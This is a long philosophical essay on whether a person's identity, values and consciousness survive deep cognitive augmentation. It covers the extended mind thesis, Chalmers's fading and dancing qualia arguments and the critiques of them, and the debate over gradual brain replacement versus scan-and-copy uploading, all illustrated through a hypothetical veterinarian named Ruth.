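# Whether a person's identity and values survive deep cognitive augmentation

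## What it means to remain the same person with the same values

Cognitive augmentation means adding to or replacing part of a person's thinking with artificial components, inside or outside the skull. A phone that stores someone's appointments is a mild example. Engineers are also building devices that read brain signals or stimulate brain tissue, and some people hope to go much further. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has called for "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence" (Turner and Schneider, 2020, *Could You Merge With AI?*). Whether someone would remain the same person after such a merger is partly an old question. Philosophers have argued about personal identity since the beginning of Western philosophy, usually by imagining cases such as brain transplants and copying machines. The new devices also raise questions about values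 and control that the older debate mostly did not address.

### One case, three questions

Suppose a vet named Ruth owns a small practice. In her fifties she starts asking an AI adviser about money, staff and a long quarrel with her sister, and she follows most of its advice. A few years later surgeons give her an implant that ranks her options while she is still thinking about them and steadies her moods, which had been bad. Then a disease begins to kill her brain tissue. The surgeons replace the failing regions one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work, while the rest of her brain keeps running. The woman who wakes after the last operation answers to Ruth's name and remembers the practice. She sells it to a chain that Ruth at fifty would have refused to deal with, and she doesn't find the sale odd.

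Is this woman Ruth? Does she hold Ruth's values? And is she in control? That is, do her actions, and the aims of the devices that help produce them, depend on what she wants and has reason to do?

The first two questions are easy to confuse because "the same person" has two meanings in ordinary English. Numerical identity means being one and the same individual, and qualitative identity means being exactly alike. Two copies of this morning's newspaper are qualitatively identical but not numerically identical. Ruth at fifty is numerically identical to Ruth at five, though she is very different. Friends might also say that a man has been a different person since his divorce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* treats it as a common confusion to read such remarks as claims about numerical identity, since they concern what sort of person someone is and presuppose that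 he has survived.

Value continuity holds when the later agent cares about largely the same things as the earlier one, for largely the same reasons. If Ruth still treats strays for free, but only because the implant keeps putting that option at the top of the list, her conduct has survived, but it is doubtful that the value has. Value drift is cumulative change in an agent's values that she did not choose, or would not have approved as a whole. The sale of the practice may be drift, or it may be what Ruth would have come to by sixty-five without the implant, since people's values change anyway. An observer could not tell which from the sale alone.

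The three questions can easily have different answers. A banker who enters a monastery after thinking it over for ten years is numerically the same man and was in control throughout, but his values are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case in which the first two answers are reversed. A machine scans whoever steps into one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. Both people wake up with the same apparent memories and believe they are the original. The duplicate is mistaken, because he is a different person who has all of the original's values.

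A person can lose control of what she does while her identity and values stay the same. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that an outsider could hijack a brain-computer interface, a device that connects a brain directly to a computer. A woman who steered her wheelchair through such a device would still be the same person with the same values if a hijacker sent the chair somewhere she did not choose. Erler and Müller add a harder case, in which the harmful command comes from the user's own brain, but from an automatic thought over which she has little or no control.

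So a clinic that could prove Ruth's values intact would have proved nothing, on some theories of identity, about whether Ruth is still there.

### What makes someone the same individual

Theories of personal identity are attempts to state what it takes for a past or future being to be someone who exists now, and they conflict.

On the biological view, a person is a living human organism and lasts as long as the organism does, whatever happens to her mind. Moving Ruth's brain into another body would be an organ transplant, like moving a liver, and would leave Ruth behind without a brain. Most people find that hard to accept. But the view fits the ordinary belief that each of us was once a foetus, even though no adult has any psychological link to that foetus.

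According to psychological views, a person survives by inheriting mental features, such as memories, beliefs and preferences, from her earlier self. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of this view. Narrative accounts, on which the story a person tells about her life makes her who she is, are also psychological views.

On further-fact views, identity is something beyond bodily and mental continuity, and the best-known candidate is an immaterial soul. Continuity of either kind is then evidence that Ruth has survived, but it doesn't guarantee that she has. No brain scan or memory test could settle whether her soul had stayed with the altered brain.

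No-self views deny that there is anyone whose survival is in question. On these views, there are only thoughts and impressions, and "I" is a grammatical convenience. Susan Schneider, in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), a book extract in Nautilus, notes that someone who believes this might still choose radical augmentation because they want a more intelligent successor to exist.

The psychological view needs some repair. On its simplest version, a past person is you if you can remember her experiences. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, yet the old woman is not the student. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

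The usual repair separates two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory, an intention or a lasting value, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The old woman is fully continuous with the student despite having little connectedness with her. Ruth could be in the same position after enough small changes, each harmless on its own. But two later people could both be continuous with one earlier person, so many philosophers add that continuity must not branch. Derek Parfit drew the more radical conclusion that identity is not what matters in survival.

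Biological views of identity can disagree about artificial brain parts. Turner and Schneider discuss brain-based materialism, a position close to the organism view, on which a person is essentially the matter of her body and brain, and thought cannot move to another material. They conclude that replacing brain parts with AI components would end the person. A defender of the organism view need not agree. If a brain transplant is like a liver transplant, an artificial brain region might be like an artificial heart valve, and the organism could survive with it.

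### Where a person stops

None of these theories makes trouble for the first stage of Ruth's story. Nobody supposes that she risks her existence by asking a computer for advice, because everybody assumes that the computer is outside her. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, attacked that assumption. (A footnote explains that the two philosophers appear in order of how strongly they believe the thesis. Clark comes first.)

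"The Extended Mind," by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, opens with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often press the button to discover whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. If a player had a neural implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The computation has the same structure when a player uses the button, but it is spread across player and machine. The remaining difference is that some of it happens outside the skull, and whether that matters is the point at issue. This comparison leads to what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds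 that if a process in the world would count as cognitive if it happened in someone's head, it counts as cognitive where it is.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processing to belief. Inga hears of an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even though nothing inside his body would have been different.

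They do not let just any resource in. Otto's notebook has four features that support the claim:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- The information is available without difficulty.
- He endorses what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure that belief requires past conscious endorsement. Otto's access to his notebook has to be reliable but need not be perfect, since Inga's memory also fails her when she sleeps or drinks. They also accept that Otto is an organism together with his notebook, so tampering with the notebook could in some cases be as morally serious as tampering with Otto.

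The oldest objection, which Frederick Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert pressed, is that interacting with a mind is not the same as being part of one, just as a walking stick affects every step without being part of the leg. Philosophers still disagree about where to draw the line. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) avoids this dispute by arguing that even if an AI system is only scaffolding for someone's reasoning, whoever takes it away owes a justification in proportion to what the removal cuts off. That seems right, and it means that some practical conclusions don't depend on settling the metaphysics.

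Clark applied the thesis to generative AI in two 2025 papers, one of them written with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes. Ruth's adviser does not fit the thesis easily. It may always be at hand, but language models make mistakes that sound confident, so a sensible user checks their output. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a model used well fails the condition of automatic endorsement and is "consulted, not extended". This uncomfortably implies that the less carefully Ruth uses her adviser, the better it qualifies as part of her mind. The condition of past endorsement is even harder to meet, because much of a generative system's output is new to her.

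Other writers set looser conditions. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), "second wave" theorists do not require a tool to work as the brain does. It need only complement the brain, so that the joint process would be different without it. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI system becomes part of its user's cognition: the system and its user adapt to each other, they causally affect each other, and the system does the equivalent of a cognitive function. These criteria don't include trust, so a system that Ruth resented and second-guessed might still qualify.

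Smart, Clowes and Clark's *ChatGPT, extended* (2025) bears on Ruth's second stage. They gave a language model access to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, and asked whether the database was to the model what the notebook is to Otto. They decided that it was not, because Otto looks things up himself, whereas in their system a separate app searched the database and handed the results to the model. They saw no good reason to count the app as part of the model's extended system rather than the model as part of the app's. The three do not all agree on how much this matters. If it does matter, then contrary to the natural view, the implant in Ruth's skull may have a weaker claim to be part of her than the adviser on her desk. She questions the adviser when she chooses to, whereas the implant ranks her options before she has asked for anything.

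### Kinds of augmentation

Turner and Schneider sort enhancements mainly by technology: implants, drugs, external devices, biological changes, education and mental training, and the speculative uploading of a mind to a computer. For questions about identity and values, sorting by the part of a person's cognition affected is more useful, because a notebook and a chip may serve the same function.

| What it touches | Example | What it puts in doubt |
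|---|---|---|
| Input | An implant that feeds the visual cortex; software that picks what someone reads | Whether she still judges from the world or from a selection of it |
| Memory | Otto's notebook; an artificial hippocampus, replacing the brain structure that forms new memories | Which past she carries forward |
| Motivation | The part of Ruth's implant that steadies her moods | Whether her values are continuous |
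| Action | A robotic arm or speech synthesiser driven by brain signals | Who did it |
| Decision | Ruth's adviser; the part of the implant that ranks her options | Whether the choice is hers |
| Tissue | Ruth's replaced brain regions | Whether she is numerically the same person |

A change in one row can cause a change in another. An adviser that never touches Ruth's moods can still change what she wants by changing what she does for several years. In some of the proposals that Erler and Müller review, a moral adviser would work out the implications of the user's own stated values. In another, it would ask the user Socratic questions. Either approach might leave the user's values unchanged or shift them a long way.

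The distinction between therapy, which restores normal function, and enhancement, which goes beyond it, doesn't help much in judging whether someone remains the same person with the same values. Steadying Ruth's moods is therapy, but it could change what she cares about more than enhancing her mental arithmetic would.

Decision aids are widespread in late 2026. Margondai and colleagues cite survey figures from late 2025 in which 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI. Action implants are in human trials. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes people with paralysis using them to move cursors and robotic arms. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a motor neuron disease, can now talk through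 one for twelve hours at a stretch. Among input devices, cochlear implants are decades old, but Neuralink had not yet put its visual implant into a person when Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision* appeared on December 3. Deep brain stimulation, a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease, can alter mood and motivation, and artificial hippocampi are in development. An implant that ranks a person's options and the piece-by-piece replacement of a working brain are both still hypothetical.

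## Whether consciousness survives when neurons are replaced one by one

The last stage of Ruth's story assumes that the woman who wakes after the final operation is conscious. She talks, remembers the practice and sells it, but artificial parts that did everything her neurons did might produce all of that behaviour without any experience. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the best-known argument that experience would survive. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts.) Zenon Pylyshyn and others had already imagined swapping neurons for chips one at a time, and Chalmers used that scenario to argue about what consciousness depends on.

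### Organisational invariance

Chalmers defends a principle of organisational invariance, which says that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of this organisation lists the system's components, the possible states of each, and the rules for the system's outputs and for how each component's next state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of all the components. It leaves out what the components are made of. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably enough.

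Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organisation at that grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the condition about states, Ruth's sleeping twin might count as her isomorph, even though the twin doesn't share her experiences.

The principle is about the laws of nature. Chalmers accepts that an unconscious isomorph of a person is conceivable and perhaps logically possible, but he thinks none could exist in the actual world. Because the principle is conditional, it could be true even if only living tissue can have a brain's organisation, as Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

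### Fading qualia

Suppose the principle is false, and Chalmers has a silicon isomorph, Robot, with no experience at all. A series of cases connects them. In the first, a surgeon has replaced one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that responds to electrical and chemical signals exactly as the neuron did. In the second, the surgeon has replaced two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons remain. Every system in the series is an isomorph of Chalmers, so if he is at a basketball game exclaiming at the bright red and yellow uniforms, each would exclaim in the same way.

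Chalmers has vivid experiences. If Robot has none, experience must either stop abruptly somewhere in the series of neuron replacements between them or fade out gradually. Otherwise, experience persists to the end of the series and Robot is conscious.

If experience stopped abruptly, replacing a single neuron with a chip could end a person's entire experience of watching a basketball game. A surgeon could then switch the experience off and on by swapping the neuron and chip back and forth. If the surgeon instead replaced that neuron bit by bit, the change of a few molecules would have to end the experience, and no known fundamental law has a jump of that kind. In some physical systems a tiny cause has a huge effect, but the effect still passes through intermediate values, so Chalmers counts such cases as fading.

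Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez tried to rescue sudden loss in 2024 with an equation for the vividness of experience, H:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L corresponds to the number of active neurons. A vivid state can sustain itself while L is above −1/4, but just below that value H falls to zero. Mogensen replies that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, H would pass through every intermediate value as it fell, so there would still be a period of faint experience.

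If consciousness fades gradually as neurons are replaced, then someone partway through the process must have partly faded experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe. Where Chalmers would see bright red uniforms, Joe sees tepid pink ones, and he hears a roaring crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe's brain still functions as the original did, so he praises the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He is conscious and reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that Joe's experience never faded.

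John Searle described a patient who knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could support this horror. In his own example, Joe's remaining neurons work as they did before the replacement, when they supported no such thoughts. Unless beliefs can be independent of everything happening in the brain, Joe believes that he is enjoying a basketball game.

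Real patients can be badly mistaken about their experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's isn't. In 2023 the philosopher Ned Block objected that Joe does have a pathology, because the processes he uses to inspect his own experience are misfiring. Block added that calling Joe healthy merely because he functions the same way Chalmers does begs the question. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair but expects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument, since something very odd is going on in Joe's case.

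### Dancing qualia

Even if this argument works, Robot might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where Chalmers sees red. Chalmers argues against this separately. He divides the series into stages at which surgeons have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent and so on. If Robot did see blue, at least two neighbouring stages would have to differ noticeably, because red and blue are too far apart for about ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other.

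Suppose the silicon circuit that makes the difference between those two stages is installed as a backup beside the neurons it copies, with a switch to choose between them. When the subject flips the switch, his experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue, and it changes back when he flips the switch again. But his functional organisation is the same in both positions, so he can stare at the apple and flip the switch all afternoon without noticing any change.

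Chalmers keeps the replaced portion small because, if the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Even if experience continues throughout, whether the same person survives is a separate question. Chalmers concedes that the argument cannot exclude very slight differences, such as between two neighbouring shades of red. In 1995 he thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he has since come to prefer fading qualia.

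### Can a chip do what a neuron does?

Both arguments assume that chips can match neurons exactly. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that chips could not do this, because a neuron's activity depends on its metabolism, on electromagnetic fields and on very fine timing, so a brain with non-living parts would work differently inside and eventually behave differently. Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) brings together much of the biological detail.

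A chip that replaced a neuron would have to reproduce more than its firing. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, passes through cell membranes, so a chip with sensors only at the neuron's synapses would not detect it. Astrocytes, once considered mere support cells, also affect behaviour, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. A single branch of a neuron can produce its own local spikes and release transmitter without affecting the rest of the cell, so it isn't clear that the neuron is the right unit to copy. Neurons also change with use, so a chip that matched a neuron perfectly at first would have to keep changing as the neuron would have.

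A chip that simulated all this chemistry would have to keep pace with a living brain and fit in the space of a cell. Cao notes that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computation.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds a 2023 finding that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products. A chip has no such by-products, so to fire at the right moments it would have to calculate how much a living cell in its place would have accumulated. Seth believes that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are, and that life need not be carbon-based. In his view, what a brain does is inseparable from what it is, unlike a program, which can be separated from the computer that runs it. Function sometimes depends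 on physical details in silicon too. When Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to configure computer chips, some of the results worked only with a particular physical layout, and others only at a particular room temperature.

Block has also defended a biological requirement. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel's *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, he argued in 2025 that similarity to humans, at the right level of functional or biological description, is the only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to something non-human.

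Chalmers anticipated the objection that silicon might not be able to duplicate a neuron. He replied that this would not count against the principle of organisational invariance, because there would then be no silicon isomorphs for it to cover. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. But if the principle covers no artificial parts, it would not reassure Ruth. Seth's impatience with thought experiments that "just imagine" the duplicate seems justified if the aim is to learn what would happen to an actual patient.

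The biological case against exact duplicates is strong, but it is weaker against duplicates that are only good enough. Cao approvingly quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta's observation that living systems keep their functions steady while their small parts are constantly disturbed, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape. Cao and Chirimuuta may disagree about whether a different material could maintain the same patterns. If Ruth's brain tolerates much chemical variation from hour to hour without affecting her experience, a chip may not need to copy every detail of that chemistry, though nobody yet knows how much of it matters.

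### Whether the patient would notice

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed turning the thought experiment into a test. Surgeons would replace the patient's brain with chips, one small part at a time. After each replacement, the patient would introspect and report whether any part of her experience had gone. If it had, the surgeons would stop. If she reached the end without noticing a loss, that would be evidence that the chips support consciousness.

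David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel criticised this chip test in 2021, and Schwitzgebel has since applied the objection to Chalmers's argument in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). The person who needs convincing is someone who doubts that a fully silicon brain would be conscious. Such a brain would certainly claim to be conscious, so the doubter already distrusts its reports. She should also distrust the reports of a brain with one neuron left, and it is hard to see why she should begin to trust them halfway along, where the fading is supposed to happen. She could extend her trust forwards from the human end of the series or her distrust backwards from the silicon end, and nothing in the set-up favours either. Someone who trusts the reports all the way along already accepts that the silicon brain is conscious, and so doesn't need the test.

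Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, had already explained how the error could arise. His deliberately simplified example treats introspection as a module at the front of the brain that receives signals from the visual cortex at the back. If the visual cortex were replaced with silicon that sent exactly the same signals, the module would produce a report of red whether or not the person experienced red. Similarly, someone with good eyesight would mistake the color of a red tree if she saw it through a device that turned its light green.

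The objection removes the evidence for Chalmers's conclusion, but it doesn't show that experience would fade, and Schwitzgebel does not reject the conclusion. Chalmers says there is no point in carrying out the dancing qualia experiment, because the subject is bound to report that nothing changed. He expects that report to strengthen the case for his principle. But if the subject would give the same report whether or not their experience changed, the report is not evidence for either hypothesis.

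### Experience with no definite end

Mogensen accepts that conscious people are generally right about their own experience, but he denies that the replacement series contains anyone who is definitely conscious and definitely wrong. His denial depends on two assumptions.

One possibility is that consciousness has vague boundaries. Suppose that a conscious experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, and no single neuron marks the point where the mixture stops being a brain. So in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether Joe has Chalmers's vivid experience. He definitely has no other experience, pink or otherwise, because no other pattern is present. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle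 that is replaced with gold a speck at a time. At some point it is unclear whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

This would not be enough if the surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first. The visual part of Joe's brain would then be plainly silicon and the rest plainly neural. It seems he would definitely hear the crowd and definitely see nothing, while insisting that he saw the uniforms. He would again be the kind of deluded subject that Chalmers finds implausible.

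So Mogensen also assumes holism: activity in one region is conscious only as part of a pattern that spans the brain. On this assumption, the neurons for hearing cannot produce a conscious sound by themselves. If the whole pattern counts as brain activity, Joe has the entire experience, including sight. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of the experience. Joe differs from people with ordinary cortical blindness because his brain-wide pattern contains visual information and theirs does not.

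Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On this view, replacing a single neuron would end Joe's experience, which Mogensen tries to make less strange with an analogy. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Perhaps the physical basis of an experience can decay in the same way while the world it presents stays vivid.

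Chalmers is in an awkward position here because he accepts a form of holism. Someone who rejects it might agree with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But that activity need not be available for report, so people could be wrong about their experience in ordinary circumstances, which Chalmers has to deny.

Functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, can deny that it is ever vague whether a system is conscious. Chalmers shares the common intuition that there is always a definite answer. Mogensen replies that this comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false, since brains have vague boundaries, as do most physical things that one might identify with consciousness.

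They can also ask why the material should matter. The molecules in a brain change constantly while its functions stay the same. If experience depended on such details, Chalmers argues, people's qualia might be changing all the time without their noticing. A biological theorist can reply that those changes all take place within neural tissue, but she still has to explain why replacing the tissue would affect experience when those changes don't. A commenter on *How to resist the fading qualia argument* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that introspection responds only to causal details that a brain shares with its simulation, so it gives a person no better reason to believe they are conscious than it gives a simulation of their brain.

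Mogensen has shown that someone who already thinks consciousness is biological can keep that view without accepting a case as strange as Joe's, but he hasn't given anyone else a reason to adopt it. On this view, Ruth's experience would never dim, but after some of the operations there would be no fact about whether she was experiencing anything.

### An argument from other planets

Pober and Schwitzgebel think the sceptics about duplication are right, and they argue for artificial or alien consciousness without relying on duplication. They assume that at least a thousand species with roughly human powers of planning, communication and cooperation exist at some time in the observable universe. That is one per billion galaxies, while the median estimate in a recent survey of scientists was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. Such species probably differ in their chemistry.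 Life in clouds of sulphuric acid, for instance, might use silicon widely alongside carbon. It would then be suspiciously lucky if only creatures made as humans are had experiences. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) defended this assumption of mediocrity in an earlier paper, by analogy with the Copernican idea that the Earth has no special place in the universe.

Some readers of Schwitzgebel's *New Paper in Draft*, the post that announced the argument, complained that estimates of alien civilisations assume much of what needs to be shown. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that computer chips can support consciousness. Pober would assume that present chips cannot until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is open to the possibility. The argument also gives Ruth little help, because she wants to know whether her own experience would continue through a change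 of material, and a conscious alien made of a different material from birth is poor evidence about that.

### If the parts are only approximate

Even if surgeons could never build an exact duplicate, they might build a close copy. Organisational invariance does not apply to systems that are merely similar, but one can try to extend it. If systems with exactly the same organisation have identical experiences, and slight changes in organisation never cause sudden jumps in experience, then a close copy should have nearly the same experience. Chalmers's case against sudden loss supports the second premise. But closeness is hard to measure. A chip might match 99.9 per cent of a neuron's spikes and not respond to nitric oxide at all. Whether that difference is small depends on which functions consciousness requires, which the two sides dispute.

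Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about artificially reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's functions matter in those cases. She has doubts about reproducing the whole collection of processes that make up ordinary mental life. So an artificial replacement for one small region of Ruth's brain is much more likely to work than the full series of operations.

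Imperfect parts would also make Ruth's reports more informative. Joe cannot notice that his experience has faded, because he functions exactly as before. In ordinary life, experience and function decline together, as when someone falling asleep has duller experiences and responds less. If a poor implant dulled Ruth's colour vision, she might start confusing reds, or complain, and the chip test could catch that kind of failure.

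Surgeons who checked patients' behavior and reports after each replacement could still miss a loss of consciousness. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), distinguishes two versions of the view that consciousness needs biology. On the first, non-living parts would fall short in some broad ability, such as flexible learning, and observers could in principle detect the shortfall. On the second, a system could have all the broad abilities of a conscious person and still lack experience because it lacked some fine-grained biological process. Schwitzgebel thinks the second version needs a good argument, since it gives consciousness no psychological function, but he doesn't rule it out. If it is true, surgeons who kept only the parts that left patients behaving normally and reporting no change would become very good at making parts that preserve reports,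 whether or not those parts preserved experience.

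## Whether the person survives gradual replacement, copying and enhancement

Even if Ruth's artificial brain regions support experience, so that the woman who wakes after the last operation is conscious, she might not be Ruth. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that a person and a molecule-for-molecule twin would share a functional organisation and still be two people. He then gives one argument that a person could survive the gradual replacement of their brain, and another that they could not survive as a copy.

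### One per cent a month

Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. A month later they replace another 1 per cent, and after 100 months no neurons remain. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. After each operation, the patient is the same person as he was a month earlier.
2. If that is true of every operation, the patient after 100 months is Dave.
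3. So the patient after 100 months is Dave.

The step from single months to the whole series relies on the transitivity of identity, which is hard to dispute and is the same rule that defeated the simple memory test. Someone who rejects the argument will probably say that one of the operations kills Dave, but must then explain how he could die from losing 1 per cent of a brain that goes on working as before. The surgeons could also divide the fatal operation into smaller ones, until the replacement of a single neuron had to be what killed him. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so if losing one could be fatal, people might be dying every day without anybody noticing.

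Arguments of this form, which philosophers call sorites arguments, can go wrong, however. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing grain after grain eventually does. An opponent could say that "the same person" is vague in the way "heap" is, so that halfway through the series there is no fact about whether the patient is Dave, or that survival comes in degrees. On this second view, the patient at month 40 survives almost entirely as the patient at month 41, but Dave survives only partly as either of them, and by month 100 the surgeons have gradually killed him.

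Chalmers finds both replies counterintuitive. He also asks why anyone should think that Dave is slowly dying, since the matter in a normal brain also changes over the years and nobody thinks this is fatal. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a biological theorist can again accept natural turnover within living tissue and still object to silicon. She has a reason to think the two ends of the series differ, so vague cases in the middle are no more a problem for her view than they are for the belief that heaps exist.

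Chalmers has a better argument, which relies on continuous experience rather than on adding up small steps. If Dave is awake the whole time, no single replacement interrupts his experience, so one stream of consciousness runs from the first operation to the last, and it is hard to see whose it could be at the end if not Dave's. The argument assumes that experience survives replacement, which biological theorists reject. For those who accept that assumption, the unbroken stream is the strongest reason to think that Dave survives.

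### BioDave and DigiDave

In scan-and-copy uploading, a clinic records the structure of a brain and builds a separate artificial system from the record. Suppose the clinic scans Dave without harming him. The man who goes home is BioDave, and the new system, which is conscious and remembers Dave's life, is DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends, while DigiDave is at best a new person.

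If the scan destroys the original brain, Dave seems to die and a replica takes over his affairs. If DigiDave is not Dave when BioDave survives the scan, it is puzzling how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

Some philosophers accept that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether the original has died. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave is Dave if and only if there is no BioDave. This makes DigiDave's identity depend on what has happened to somebody else. Saying that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave lives avoids that problem, but BioDave's claim to be Dave is at least as good. If both are Dave, they must be identical to each other, even though they may be in different places doing different things. Chalmers thinks the best option for an optimist is to say that Dave survives as both without being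 identical to either, as Parfit said of a person who splits in two.

So far, it is possible that Dave would survive gradual replacement but die in a destructive scan. The two arguments conflict only if the procedures don't differ in any important way, and Chalmers suspects they may not. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over several hours, then minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced instantly, which looks a lot like destroying it and switching on a copy. Chalmers's instincts favour survival in both cases. He is reasonably confident about gradual replacement, but unsure enough about a destructive scan that he would hesitate before having one.

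### Whether speed matters

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, think this difference in confidence is a mistake. They link the two procedures through instant replacement, in which a tiny device settles beside each neuron in a brain and learns its behaviour, and all the devices take over together when someone flips a switch. They stipulate that a scan-and-copy clinic would build the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, so instant replacement and scan-and-copy differ only in where the new brain is.

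They argue that location cannot matter, because even replacement inside the skull moves each neuron's function by 10 to 100 microns, to the device next door. Anyone who thinks Dave survives a move of microns but not one of metres has to say where the limit lies. They add that over a whole brain these moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. But that total doesn't show that Dave has moved far, because it is the sum of very short moves by many separate neurons' functions.

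Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about time. They calculate that replacing a brain in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, day and night, which implies a total of 86.4 billion neurons. Replacing that many at 1,000 a second would take 1,000 days, and Dave's 100 months works out at roughly 330 a second. If 1,000 a second is safe and instant replacement is fatal, then either there is an exact rate at which patients start to die, or patients at intermediate rates are blends of an old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find both absurd, especially as every patient ends up with the same brain. They conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, and they think both do.

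They deny that they are arguing like someone who concludes that a single grain is a heap. Everybody agrees that a grain isn't a heap, whereas people disagree about whether slow and instant replacement differ. That is fair, but it means that their argument is persuasive only until someone gives a reason to think the two differ.

Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* offers one. Ordinary objects survive slow replacement of their parts but not sudden replacement. If a garage replaces a car's parts over twenty years, the owner still has the old car, but if the mechanics scrap all the parts overnight and assemble the same model from new ones, she has a new car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A car with a dented door will have a dented door tomorrow because it has one today. If a factory built a matching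 car with a matching dent, the new dent would be there because someone had copied the old one.

A new part is not yet part of the object, but becomes so by working alongside the older parts. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, then after ten units three parts are still new, and old parts do 97 per cent of the work of causing the object's next state. At five parts per unit the figure is 85 per cent, and at ten it is 70 per cent. The percentage is 100 minus three times the number of parts replaced per unit, so it falls to zero if someone replaces the whole object within three units. In instant replacement, the old brain has no part in running the new one, so Weber concludes that a different brain has replaced it.

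On Weber's view, speed matters only in relation to how long the new parts take to settle in, which answers Wiley and Koene's charge that a concern with speed is arbitrary. But Weber doesn't say how long that is for an artificial neuron. If a chip counts as old once it has exchanged a few signals with its neighbours, a fraction of a second might be enough, and surgeons could safely replace Ruth's whole brain in an afternoon. Weber would then have shown that speed matters in principle, but Ruth would have little reason to worry about it.

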